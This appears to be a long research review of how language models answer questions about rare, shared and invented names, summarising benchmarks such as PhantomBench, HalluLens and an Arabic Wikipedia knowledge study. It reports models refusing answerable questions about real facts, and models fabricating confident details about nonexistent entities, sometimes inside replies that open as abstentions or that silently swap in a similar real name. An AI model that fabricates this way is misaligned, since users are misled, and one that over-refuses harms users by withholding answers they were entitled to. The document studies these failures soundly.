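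Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the number of tokens in a name makes a difference inside a model. They matched single-token names with similar names that split into two or three tokens, and put them into prompts about fellowships, jobs, medical assessments and loans. At a middle layer, they measured the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried". On average, single-token names shifted 2 to 3 percentage points of probability towards the favourable adjectives, or towards adjectives like "worried" in the medical prompts. The effect varied by model, and in one of the three main models it reversed for loans.

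The study didn't test whether models recall facts better about people with single-token names. It also couldn't measure how often each name occurred in training text, which may affect both how the name is split and how the model represents it. Even if a single token helps a model process a name, it may not help the model identify the person. Names that get their own token are mostly common ones shared by many people, so "Emilee" narrows down the candidates more than "Emily" does, even though it may take more tokens.

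### The best-known bearer as the default

The idea that a name alone calls up its most famous bearer predates chatbots. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave older models a first name and looked at which word they predicted next. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL, with the probability of the most likely next word:

| First name | Name alone | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" | After "I want to introduce you to my best friend," |
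|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 71% | Trump, 99% | Trump, 93% | Trump, 34% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 81% | Clinton, 92% | Clinton, 83% | Clinton, 47% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 11% | Netanyahu, 79% | Franklin, 61% | No surname |
| Marco | Rubio, 15% | Rubio, 98% | Polo, 68% | No surname |

A few words of context were enough to switch "Marco" from a senator to a medieval traveller. Context didn't fully remove the bias towards the most dominant names, though, and even a best friend called Donald was more likely to be Trump than anyone else.

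The strength of this pull seems to depend on how much of a name's use belongs to one person, which the entropy measure in the first section captures. Fame alone doesn't determine it. Robert Mueller had 322,466 mentions in the media data and Hillary Clinton 373,952, yet "Robert" on its own barely suggested Mueller, and the model gave its most likely next word a probability of only 2 per cent. Robert was the third most common male name in US census data, while Hillary ranked 788th among female names.

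Which person a model associates with a name depends partly on its training text. Given only a first name, GPT-2 XL, trained on web pages, completed it with the expected surname for 51 per cent of people prominent in the news. The original GPT, trained mainly on fiction, did so for none of them. Predicting "Trump" after "Donald" is a reasonable forecast of how web text continues, and doesn't prove that a model would give Trump's birthday when asked about a different Donald. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses these associations to guess someone's nationality, by asking a model for famous people with the same or a similar name.

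There is therefore fairly strong evidence that models default to the best-known meaning of a bare name, at least when one meaning dominates. The evidence is weaker for questions that include a clue. Sedova and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored even a direct clue, but both meanings of each name they tested were well known, and one was always a company. Hu and colleagues found that models even made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but their questions named both candidates.

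Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested cases more like the peat surveyor's. They asked 36 recent models about 4,685 people and things, giving each name with a short description of the person's role, employer and field. A reply counted as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the question hadn't supplied, so a biography of a namesake scored zero. On average, 40 per cent of the models recognised an ordinary working researcher, and 12 per cent recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. So models often can't give a correct fact about a less famous person, even when the question includes the person's role and employer.

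Li and Shi also tested whether a better clue would help. For 11 creators of software or methods, they added what the person had made to the prompt, and recognition changed by an average of −0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that a prompt can't create recognition that isn't already in the model. That is probably true of facts the model never learned, but the test may underestimate the value of a clue. A model could originally earn credit by naming the creator's best-known work, but once the prompt included that fact, the model had to produce another one. Losing the easiest answer could have offset the benefit of a clue that helped some models find the right person.

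Shared names may be one reason why models recognize some people more often than others. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, recognition of 345 researchers correlated at 0.58 with their citations, and an audit identified name uniqueness as one factor behind the remaining differences. According to Li and Shi, the same work also found that recognition was about half as high for researchers with East Asian surnames. Many of these surnames are widely shared when written in the Latin alphabet, but there may also be less English text about the people who have them. Shared names also caused errors in the citation data, where some counts belonged to a researcher with the same name in a different field.

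"Unknown", an invented biography and an accurate biography of someone else all get a recognition score of zero, so the scores don't show how often models describe a namesake instead. But Li and Shi have released the models' replies, so researchers could check the wrong ones against the records of everyone with the same name. This would show how many describe a better-known person, and whether that happens more often when the intended person is rare.

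## Tests with names that refer to nothing

To mark an answer about the peat surveyor's birthplace, a grader has to know where she was born, and such facts are often hard to find for rare entities. Names that refer to nothing avoid this problem. If there has never been a "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", any founding year a model gives for it is fabricated, so the grader only has to check whether the model abstained. Researchers can also make new names whenever the old ones appear in training text. However, because there are no facts about these names to recall, such a test can't show whether a model knows anything.

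### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench by recombining parts of real names. For entities, most of which are events, a program found the most common two- and three-word sequences in each category, such as "Methods in" for conferences, and joined each to a rarer word or phrase from the same category. This produced names like "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference and "Battle for Wagner" for a historical event. For technical terms, the program replaced half the words of a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry".

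The researchers then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded every name they found there. Of the 109,573 candidates, 31,001 appeared in the documents, 5,549 of them more than a thousand times. Recombining words at random therefore often produces a phrase already in use, which suggests that two real things could easily end up with the same descriptive name.

Removing some of the names that followed overused patterns left 62,411, of which 25,510 are names of entities and the rest are technical terms. A later web search suggested that 4.6 per cent of a sample might be real, but excluding those names did not change any fabrication rate by much more than one percentage point.

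The benchmark leaves out people to protect privacy, so its entities have descriptive names rather than shared personal ones.

### Asking whether something exists and asking where it happened

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on every name. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified a reply as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for context, suggested that the name was a typo, or made a clearly hedged guess based on the words in the name. The fabrication rate is the share of replies that did not abstain.

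When asked whether an invented entity exists, the six models treated it as real 16 per cent of the time on average. The rate was higher for questions that presuppose the entity exists: 22 per cent for questions about dates, 29 per cent for places and 33 per cent for the meaning of the name. The table gives fabrication rates for a sample of 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
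|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS confirmed that only 5 per cent of the names referred to something real, but it gave a location for 80 per cent. So for at least 75 per cent of the names, it gave a location for something it had not confirmed to exist.

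The presupposition is probably only part of the cause, because the questions also call for different kinds of answer. A model can answer "no" to a question about existence, but the most natural reply to a question about a place is a place name. Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite pattern, fabricating less about dates and places than about existence.

An invented name sometimes contains a possible answer. All six models tested on the full benchmark gave a place more often than a date for invented festivals. Qwen 3 8B gave a place 34 per cent of the time and a date 11 per cent. A model asked where the Melbourne Screams festival is held can say Melbourne. PhantomBench counts that as fabrication, although the same guess would probably be right for a real festival with such a name.

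The wording of a presupposition matters too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on questions containing false assumptions about health, science or general knowledge, and varied how strongly each question expressed its assumption. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false assumptions, and their responses still depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption.

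### The Delta Air train crash

One of the invented entities is the "Delta Air train crash", which combines an airline's name with a railway accident. When asked where the crash happened, Gemma 3 12B answered that it happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision of a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but added a fabricated story about a derailment that grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta.

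The Qwen reply shows that an abstention can still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false or non-existent. A user who asks about a rare entity may find such a reply especially convincing because it begins with an honest admission.

Models can also replace an invented name with a similar real one without telling the user. In one case, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. Such an answer may be true of something else, as when a model gives the swimmer's birthplace for the surveyor. PhantomBench usually counts these replies as fabrications, so its fabrication rates include cases of mistaken identity. Jung and Gonen looked for such swaps but couldn't count them reliably,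 because many of the candidate replies openly suggested another name.

### Names that models invent

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of invented name in *HalluLens*. They made 8,000 by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, as in the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For another 1,950, they asked language models to brainstorm names for businesses, events and product brands. One of these is "Storyhouse", for a bookstore in Hong Kong. A real arts centre in Chester, England, has the same name, so the question refers to nothing only because it specifies a bookstore in Hong Kong.

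All 13 models they tested accepted mixed names more often than names that models had invented. (The paper's prose says the opposite, but its table is clear.)

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted model-invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

A likely reason is that a wrong pairing of two Latin words looks much like a right one, and the name contains no other clue. But the subject matter also differs, and models may easily spot names that models invented. Bang and colleagues noticed that models often recognised names they had invented as unreal, so they had two models propose names and a third combine them.

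Another weakness of model-invented names is that they repeat. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that each family of models tends to reuse its own set of names for fictional people, and that Gemini used "Aris Thorne" 93 per cent of the time. The names have since spread to real websites, sometimes in fake customer testimonials. The study found 441 pages with both "Aris Thorne" and "Lena Petrova", the name that usually accompanies it, in the title or description. If a test used these names, its questions would soon be about nonexistent people who are well documented.

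Different models also make up similar things. In *Shared Imagination*, one model wrote questions about made-up concepts in fields such as physics, and other models could answer them. Two chatbots that give the same answer about an obscure conference may therefore just be making the same guess.

Bang and colleagues also varied how common the city or country in the question was, which might have shown whether a familiar place makes an invented business more believable. But the paper reports that models accepted invented businesses least often in moderately common places, then explains why models fabricate most about those places. Because these claims conflict, the direction of the effect is unclear.

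### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models recall more rare facts, but they aren't reliably better at rejecting invented names. In the Qwen 3 family, the model with 1.7 billion parameters gave a place for 33 per cent of invented entities, the one with 14 billion for 16 per cent, and the one with 32 billion for 43 per cent. For Llama 3, the share rose from 4 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 36 per cent with 70 billion.

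The Llama comparison mixes two releases, because the smaller model is version 3.1 and the larger one is version 3.3. HalluLens includes both versions at 70 billion parameters, where version 3.3 accepted 67 per cent of the mixed names and version 3.1 accepted 41 per cent. Within version 3.1, the rates were 20, 41 and 11 per cent for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Differences in training between releases can therefore matter about as much as size.

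The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Jung and Gonen found high fabrication rates for the two reasoning models they examined, but GPT-OSS fabricated less with medium reasoning than with low reasoning. On questions about places, its rate fell from 80 to 68 per cent. However, at the medium setting it finished only about half of those replies before reaching the length limit, and the 68 per cent figure excludes the unfinished ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues found reasoning models 2 to 11 per cent more accurate than models without reasoning on questions with presuppositions.

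Specialist training doesn't consistently help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, fabricated meanings, dates and other details for 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model of the same size. BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart, at 76 per cent compared with 67 per cent. SaulLM, a legal model built on Mistral, also did worse, at 90 per cent on invented legal terms compared with 64 per cent for the general model.

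### Models that refuse real things too

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on invented names. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real names, and found that the models with the lowest fabrication rates, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on the real names.

In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 20 per cent of mixed names and 7 per cent of model-invented ones, but it also declined 83 per cent of short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined 4 per cent of those questions and accepted many more invented names. However, Claude 3 Haiku declined 64 per cent of the Wikipedia questions and still accepted 69 per cent of the mixed names, so a model that often declines questions about real facts won't necessarily reject invented names. Some of the difference may arise because the Wikipedia questions ask for precise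 details, while the questions about invented names ask only for a description.

Methods that teach a model to challenge questions can have the same drawback. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several such methods and found that as models got better at rejecting false presuppositions, they consistently became less accurate on questions whose presuppositions were true. The researchers traced this to the fact-checking step, which often rejects a presupposition just because it can't verify it. A question about the peat surveyor would be at particular risk of being wrongly rejected, since a model has little information to confirm that she existed.

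### Newer models

The newest models with PhantomBench results are Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Both fabricate less than Gemini 2.5 Pro when asked about invented entities, but 3.6 Flash does worse than 3.5 Flash on what, when and where questions. There appear to be no published results on either benchmark for the strongest models of December 2026.

Related tests suggest that some developers have made progress. Arena describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that most models answer in detail. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to object more than 70 per cent of the time. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability, and that it doesn't come from size or reasoning alone. Extended reasoning made most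 model families other than Anthropic's worse at it. Unlike a nonsensical question, though, a well-made invented name may contain no evidence that something is wrong.

Anthropic has tested its models on false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 80 per cent for Mythos Preview and 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A false premise can be a false claim about a real thing, so these scores aren't comparable with PhantomBench rates.

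Later models are not always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it answers from memory, and gives more right and more wrong answers. Chatbots that search the web are often better at rejecting invented names, as Jung and Gonen note, but part of that advantage comes from the search.

### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

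Few users ask about things that don't exist, so the value of these tests depends largely on whether models treat rare real things the same way. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names. Rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with rates for rare real names and 0.306 with rates for common ones. They counted a name as rare if it had at most 15 matches in the 3.4 billion documents, and as common if it had at least 500.

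The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance or suggesting a different name, and measured how much the proportions differed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare names, compared with about 0.4 between either of them and common names. When models abstained on common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and only declined to give the detail.

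This is good evidence that a model's general willingness to abstain carries over from invented names to rare ones. It doesn't show that the rates are equal, because the correlation would be 1 even if every model abstained half as often on rare names as on invented ones. The correlation with common names may be low partly because models seldom abstain on them, which leaves little variation to correlate. And since the comparison uses averages, it can't show which rare entities a model will make up answers about.

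A model should always abstain on an invented name, but not always on a rare real one, because it may well know something about a real conference with 12 mentions. Jung and Gonen recorded whether models answered questions about rare things, but not whether the answers were right.

The researchers defined rarity by matches for the name, so the correlation of 0.777 applies to rare entities with distinctive names. It does not show how models treat rare entities with shared names, such as the peat surveyor.

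### Whether the benchmark also measures generic naming

Two people rated a sample of the names for specificity and plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which were real. For specificity, the instructions gave "War in Europe" as an example of a 1 and "1920 War of Southern Sea" as an example of a 5. Invented entities averaged 2.64 for specificity and rare real ones 3.62, a statistically significant gap even though the sample had only 12 real entities. Invented entities also averaged lower for plausibility, at 3.71 against 4.29, but that difference could be due to chance. For technical terms, neither rating differed significantly between invented and real ones.

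The gap arises because the program builds every entity name around one of the most common patterns in its category, while many real names contain something particular, such as a year or a founder's name. PhantomBench's names are therefore more generic than those of the rare entities they stand for, so a high fabrication rate could reflect how generic the names are as well as the model's lack of knowledge.

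The benchmark's appendix offers a partial test. None of these names appears in the documents, so they don't differ in how often they occur there. If models still fabricate more about some names than others, the cause is likely to be something about the names, though the words within them vary in frequency. Jung and Gonen asked seven models four questions about each name and correlated the number of fabrications with features of the name:

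| Feature of the name | Correlation with fabrication |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the real name it came from | 0.21 |
| Probability of the whole name, according to a language model | 0.19 |
| Similarity in meaning between its words, by one measure | 0.11 |
| The same, by a second measure | −0.03 |
| Surprise at the least expected step from one word to the next | −0.20 |

Models fabricated more about names that read smoothly and resemble real ones. At least six of the seven models showed an effect in the same direction for each feature except the second measure of similarity in meaning, but the effects were weak.

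How smoothly a name reads is also separate from how generic it is. "Geneva International Music Competition" reads smoothly but is quite specific, and "Hama Battle of Fort", one of the invented historical events, is awkward but not precise. The appendix doesn't relate the specificity ratings to fabrication, so it doesn't show whether the more generic names led to more fabrications.

Differences between categories also suggest that the name has an effect. When asked what an invented entity was, Mistral 7B fabricated an answer for 79 per cent of festivals and 36 per cent of elections, and four of the other five models also had higher rates for festivals. Almost any words can go in front of "Film Festival", while "Polish Amarante municipal election" is contradictory because Amarante is not in Poland. But the difference may also arise because real festivals are more varied and less thoroughly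 recorded than elections, so a festival unfamiliar to a model is more likely to be real than an unfamiliar election.

PhantomBench therefore probably measures some effect of naming as well as the effect of missing knowledge, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. Its rates may be too high for a rare event with a distinctive name, and more accurate for a village festival whose name is just a place and a description. Researchers could test this by inventing pairs of equally smooth names for the same kind of event, one specific and one generic, and asking the same questions about both.

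## Repeated questioning and whether models say they do not know

Researchers can look for the limits of a model's knowledge by asking it the same question about a real fact several times. Tests with invented names can't show these limits. Chatbots usually pick each token with some randomness, so their answers to identical questions can differ. A model that names the right town eight times out of eight has almost certainly learned the fact, while one right answer in eight could be luck.

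In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ask each question eight times and label the fact by how many answers are right, adapting a scheme that Zorik Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024. A fact is known if at least six answers are right (75 per cent), weak if two to five are (at least 25 per cent), and unknown otherwise. The table applies these labels to the peat surveyor, who was born in Athlone and whose famous namesake was born in Leeds.

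| Eight answers about the surveyor's birthplace | Right | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Athlone seven times, Cork once | 7 | Known |
| Athlone three times, Leeds five times | 3 | Weak |
| Athlone once, seven other Irish towns | 1 | Unknown |
| Leeds eight times | 0 | Unknown |
| "I don't know" eight times | 0 | Unknown |

"Unknown" therefore covers a model that guesses, a model that describes the swimmer and a model that abstains.

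With only eight answers, a fact's label also depends partly on chance. If a model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time in the long run, it will get at least six out of eight right about 55 per cent of the time, so the fact is almost as likely to be labelled weak as known. Aijaz and colleagues repeated the procedure on 5,004 facts with a Gemma model. About 99 per cent of unknown facts and 93 per cent of known facts kept their labels, but only 60 per cent of weak facts did.

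### Mapping 791,060 facts

The facts come from a July 2025 copy of Arabic Wikipedia. A language model that took no part in the test wrote one question in Arabic and one in English about each fact, along with the answer. The researchers put all the questions to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67 per cent for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. These shares are probably somewhat too high. When other models checked the automatic grading, they disagreed with 5 to 13 per cent of it, mostly because it had marked right answers wrong.

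Page views made little difference. For Gemma 4 12B in Arabic, 91 per cent of facts were unknown in the least popular tenth and 82 per cent in the most popular tenth. One possible reason is that even widely read articles contain details that hardly any other page repeats, so a question about a famous subject can still be about a rare fact.

The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 knew more of the facts than the 12-billion-parameter one, but at least 80 per cent remained unknown to it in both languages. The share of known facts rose from 6.5 to 12.9 per cent in Arabic and from 10 to 17 per cent in English. Of the facts the larger model didn't know, 98 per cent were also unknown to the smaller one.

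The paper's title refers to a comparison between models from different companies. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. This overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

Most of that contrast follows arithmetically from how often the models fail. If two models each fail on a random 90 per cent of facts, both fail on 81 per cent and at least one fails on 99 per cent, which gives an overlap of 0.82 with no shared cause. For the known facts, the same calculation gives 1 per cent divided by 19 per cent, or 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues calculated these chance levels for each pair of models in Arabic. Relative to chance, the models overlapped more in the facts they knew, at 5 to 12 times the chance level, than in the facts they did not know, at 1.1 to 1.6 times.

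The absolute overlap still helps predict which facts a model lacks. If one model lacks a fact, a model from another company also lacks it in 76 to 99 per cent of cases. This prediction is 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the second model lacks every fact. Asking several chatbots about a rare person is therefore a poor way to find one that can answer.

### Why more reasoning rarely recovers a missing fact

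A model writes its reasoning with the same parameters it uses to answer. Reasoning can bring up related facts that make a stored answer easier to recall, and it can rule out candidate answers. It can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthplace, that the parameters don't hold.

Letting Gemma 4 12B reason before answering raised its share of known facts from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7 per cent in English. It wrote about twice as much on unknown facts as on known ones, with an average of 1,062 tokens against 561 in Arabic. The researchers also tried the three effort settings of gpt-oss-120B on a sample of about 150,000 facts:

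| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning, in tokens | Known facts, Arabic | Known facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

Twenty times as much reasoning added less than five percentage points in Arabic and less than two in English. Even these gains overstate the benefit of high effort, because the researchers had to exclude about 16 per cent of the questions when the model reached its length limit.

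They also report that at least 98.8 per cent of the reasoning about unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This follows largely from the definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if at least seven of its eight answers are wrong.

Calderon and colleagues found reasoning much more useful, but only for facts that the models had already stored. The two findings are compatible if most of the Arabic Wikipedia facts were never stored. Aijaz and colleagues believe they were not, because the right answer never appeared in eight attempts for 91 to 98 per cent of unknown facts. However, they used the same wording every time. A model that fails such a test might still complete the original passage, which is how Calderon and colleagues tested whether a fact was stored. Aijaz and colleagues reply that a fact nobody can get out of the model is missing for practical purposes, which is fair for a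 user who asks only once.

### Finding the boundary with fewer questions

Answering each of 1.58 million questions eight times takes a lot of computing. The whole project used about 9,950 H100 GPU-hours, and labelling everything for Gemma 4 12B alone took about 39 hours on a machine with eight H100s.

Most of that work confirmed failures. If the first answer is wrong, the fact is unknown 91 to 97 per cent of the time, so the other seven answers add little. A right first answer is much less conclusive, because the fact may be either known or weak. The researchers therefore suggest repeating a question only if the first answer is right, which would cut the 39 hours to about 7.

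A probe can predict whether a fact is labelled known or unknown before the model writes anything. The researchers trained the probe, a simple classifier, on the model's hidden state at the last token before its answer, using 5,000 facts, half of them known and half that the model never got right. Given one known and one unknown fact, the probe scored the known one higher 95% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 92% for Gemma 4 12B and 89% for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 50% for guessing.

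Neither question length nor the subject's page views scored above 0.60 on this test, so the probe does detect information in the hidden states that page views don't capture. The test is easier than real use, though, because it leaves out weak facts. The controls also don't account for subject matter. If a model knows more about football than about medieval poets, a probe could score well by recognising the topic, and it would then be little help in telling one obscure poet from another.

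Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a system that checks one answer first and continues only if the model seems to know the fact. In Arabic, wrong answers fell from 90.3 to 1.6 per cent of questions, while right answers fell only from 8.5 to 6.9 per cent. A real chatbot couldn't achieve these figures, because the simulation checks the first answer against an answer key, which a real chatbot wouldn't have.

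### How often models admit ignorance

A model can fail to recall a fact every time it is asked and still almost never output an expression such as "I don't know". Aijaz and colleagues counted the unknown facts for which at least one of the eight answers included such an expression.

| Model | Unknown facts with a hedge, Arabic | Unknown facts with a hedge, English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
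| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

One hedge in eight answers is enough to count, so the rate per answer is far lower. If Llama's hedges were independent, a rate of about 9 per cent per answer would produce the 51.5 per cent. The count also relies on a list of 13 expressions across the two languages, so it would understate hedging by a model that used other wording. Still, all five models hedged more in Arabic, which suggests that how often a model hedges depends on the language of the question as well as on what the model knows.

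How often a model says it does not know also depends on the prompt. In Bang and colleagues' HalluLens tests, the same Llama model declined most short questions answerable from Wikipedia. In Aijaz and colleagues' English tests, it hedged on 5 per cent of the facts that it demonstrably could not recall. The two studies used different facts, but those in the second were hardly easier. Aijaz and colleagues told the model to "answer the question concisely", which may have made it hedge less.

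Another approach is to ask the model about its own knowledge. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could answer a question accurately, "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as a measure of confidence. On trivia questions, the small model Phi-3 gave "Yes" a higher probability for a question it could answer than for one it couldn't about 65 per cent of the time. Combining these probabilities from several layers and tokens made almost no difference on that test. This is better than chance but far below the scores of the trained probes, partly because the probes were given only clear cases.

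### Training a model to abstain

Repeated questioning can also produce training examples. Developers use it to label which facts their model knows, keep the correct answers to those, and replace the other answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on these examples. R-Tuning, a 2024 method, works roughly like this, and Chen and colleagues describe another method that adds a special "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary. More recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering only when it knows the answer.

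The labels have to come first because training a model on the correct answers to every question can backfire. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to fabricate. If nothing in the model's parameters connects the surveyor to Athlone, training it to answer "Athlone" also trains it to give a specific answer without support, and it may do the same when asked about someone else it doesn't know.

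Later experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, point instead to interference between similar names, at least where a model loses facts it already had. In both cases, the practical advice is to use known facts when training a model to answer.

Training a model to abstain risks making it also refuse questions it could have answered. Weak facts make some loss unavoidable. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 12B answered about 12 per cent of the English questions correctly, but only 10 per cent of the facts counted as known. If it abstained on all the others, it would lose at least a sixth of its right answers, but its wrong answers would fall from 88 per cent of questions to at most 2.5 per cent. That trade-off suits someone writing a biography very well, though someone who wants a lead to check in an archive may prefer the guesses.

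Real training is less exact than this. Aijaz and colleagues propose borrowing labels from another company's model as a cheap starting point, but these labels would be wrong for up to 24 per cent of the facts they mark as unknown, and the model would learn to refuse questions about facts it knows at least weakly. Training examples about one person could also affect answers about another with the same name. After learning to abstain about Ruth Palmer the surveyor, a model might become less likely to answer questions about Ruth Palmer the swimmer, or it might keep answering about the swimmer whenever the name comes up. A test that uses only distinctive names would not detect either outcome.

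### Current scores for leading models

The strongest models now recall far more than the open models in the Arabic Wikipedia study. Several tests count these models' wrong answers separately from their abstentions. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It covers fields such as law, health and business, and models answer without a search tool. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower it.

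When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, and Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 now has a net score of 67, with 79 per cent of its answers right and, by subtraction, about 12 per cent wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 did worse on the earlier version of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis. *Honesty & Hallucinations* has similar figures for Claude Mythos Preview on two of Anthropic's other tests. One uses difficult questions that people wrote, and the other covers facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language.

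| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience, earlier version | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Difficult questions written by people | Claude Mythos Preview | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Facts from single-language articles | Claude Mythos Preview | 33% | 12% | 55% |

The first two rows probably understate the improvement, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The last row is the most relevant to rare entities, because a subject with an article in only one language is likely to be local or obscure. Mythos Preview recalled far fewer of these facts, but it mostly abstained instead of guessing. On Arabic Wikipedia, the open models mostly guessed instead of abstaining. Gemma 4 12B gave wrong answers to about 90 per cent of questions and abstained on about 1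 per cent. Because the questions and prompts differ, a much smaller gap would be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

Published "hallucination rates" should be interpreted carefully. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. By this measure, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of about 57 per cent, since 12 of its 21 failures were wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, 8 per cent. A model that gets 10 per cent of questions right, gets 7 per cent wrong and declines the rest would also have a rate of 8 per cent. The rate measures how often a model's failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions, not how likely its answers are to be wrong.

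Models with similar net scores can also differ in how often they abstain. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions (57 on the other scale), which Anthropic reports as slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. However, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5.

Small differences between low hallucination rates may mean nothing. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which was then changed. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That variation is nearly as large as the rate itself.

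How often a model declines to answer can depend heavily on its instructions. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions from Google. When it asked the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". The average share of declined questions then fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

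Epoch AI's new scores therefore measure recall more cleanly, but they no longer show whether a model would abstain. The older accuracy figures reflect both recall and abstention. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and some of this rise could come from guessing more often. Haiku's tendency to abstain would help its score in a test that rewards abstaining.

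None of these scores separates rare entities from common ones, or shared names from distinctive ones.

### Errors that change with the wording and errors that recur

Asking the same question in different words gives a second kind of evidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort wrong answers by whether any change to the wording, instructions or randomness setting produces the right one. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, first instructing the models only to answer, then also allowing them to say "I don't know".

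| What happened across the variants | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, at least one admission of uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Never right, always stated as fact | 36% | 4% |

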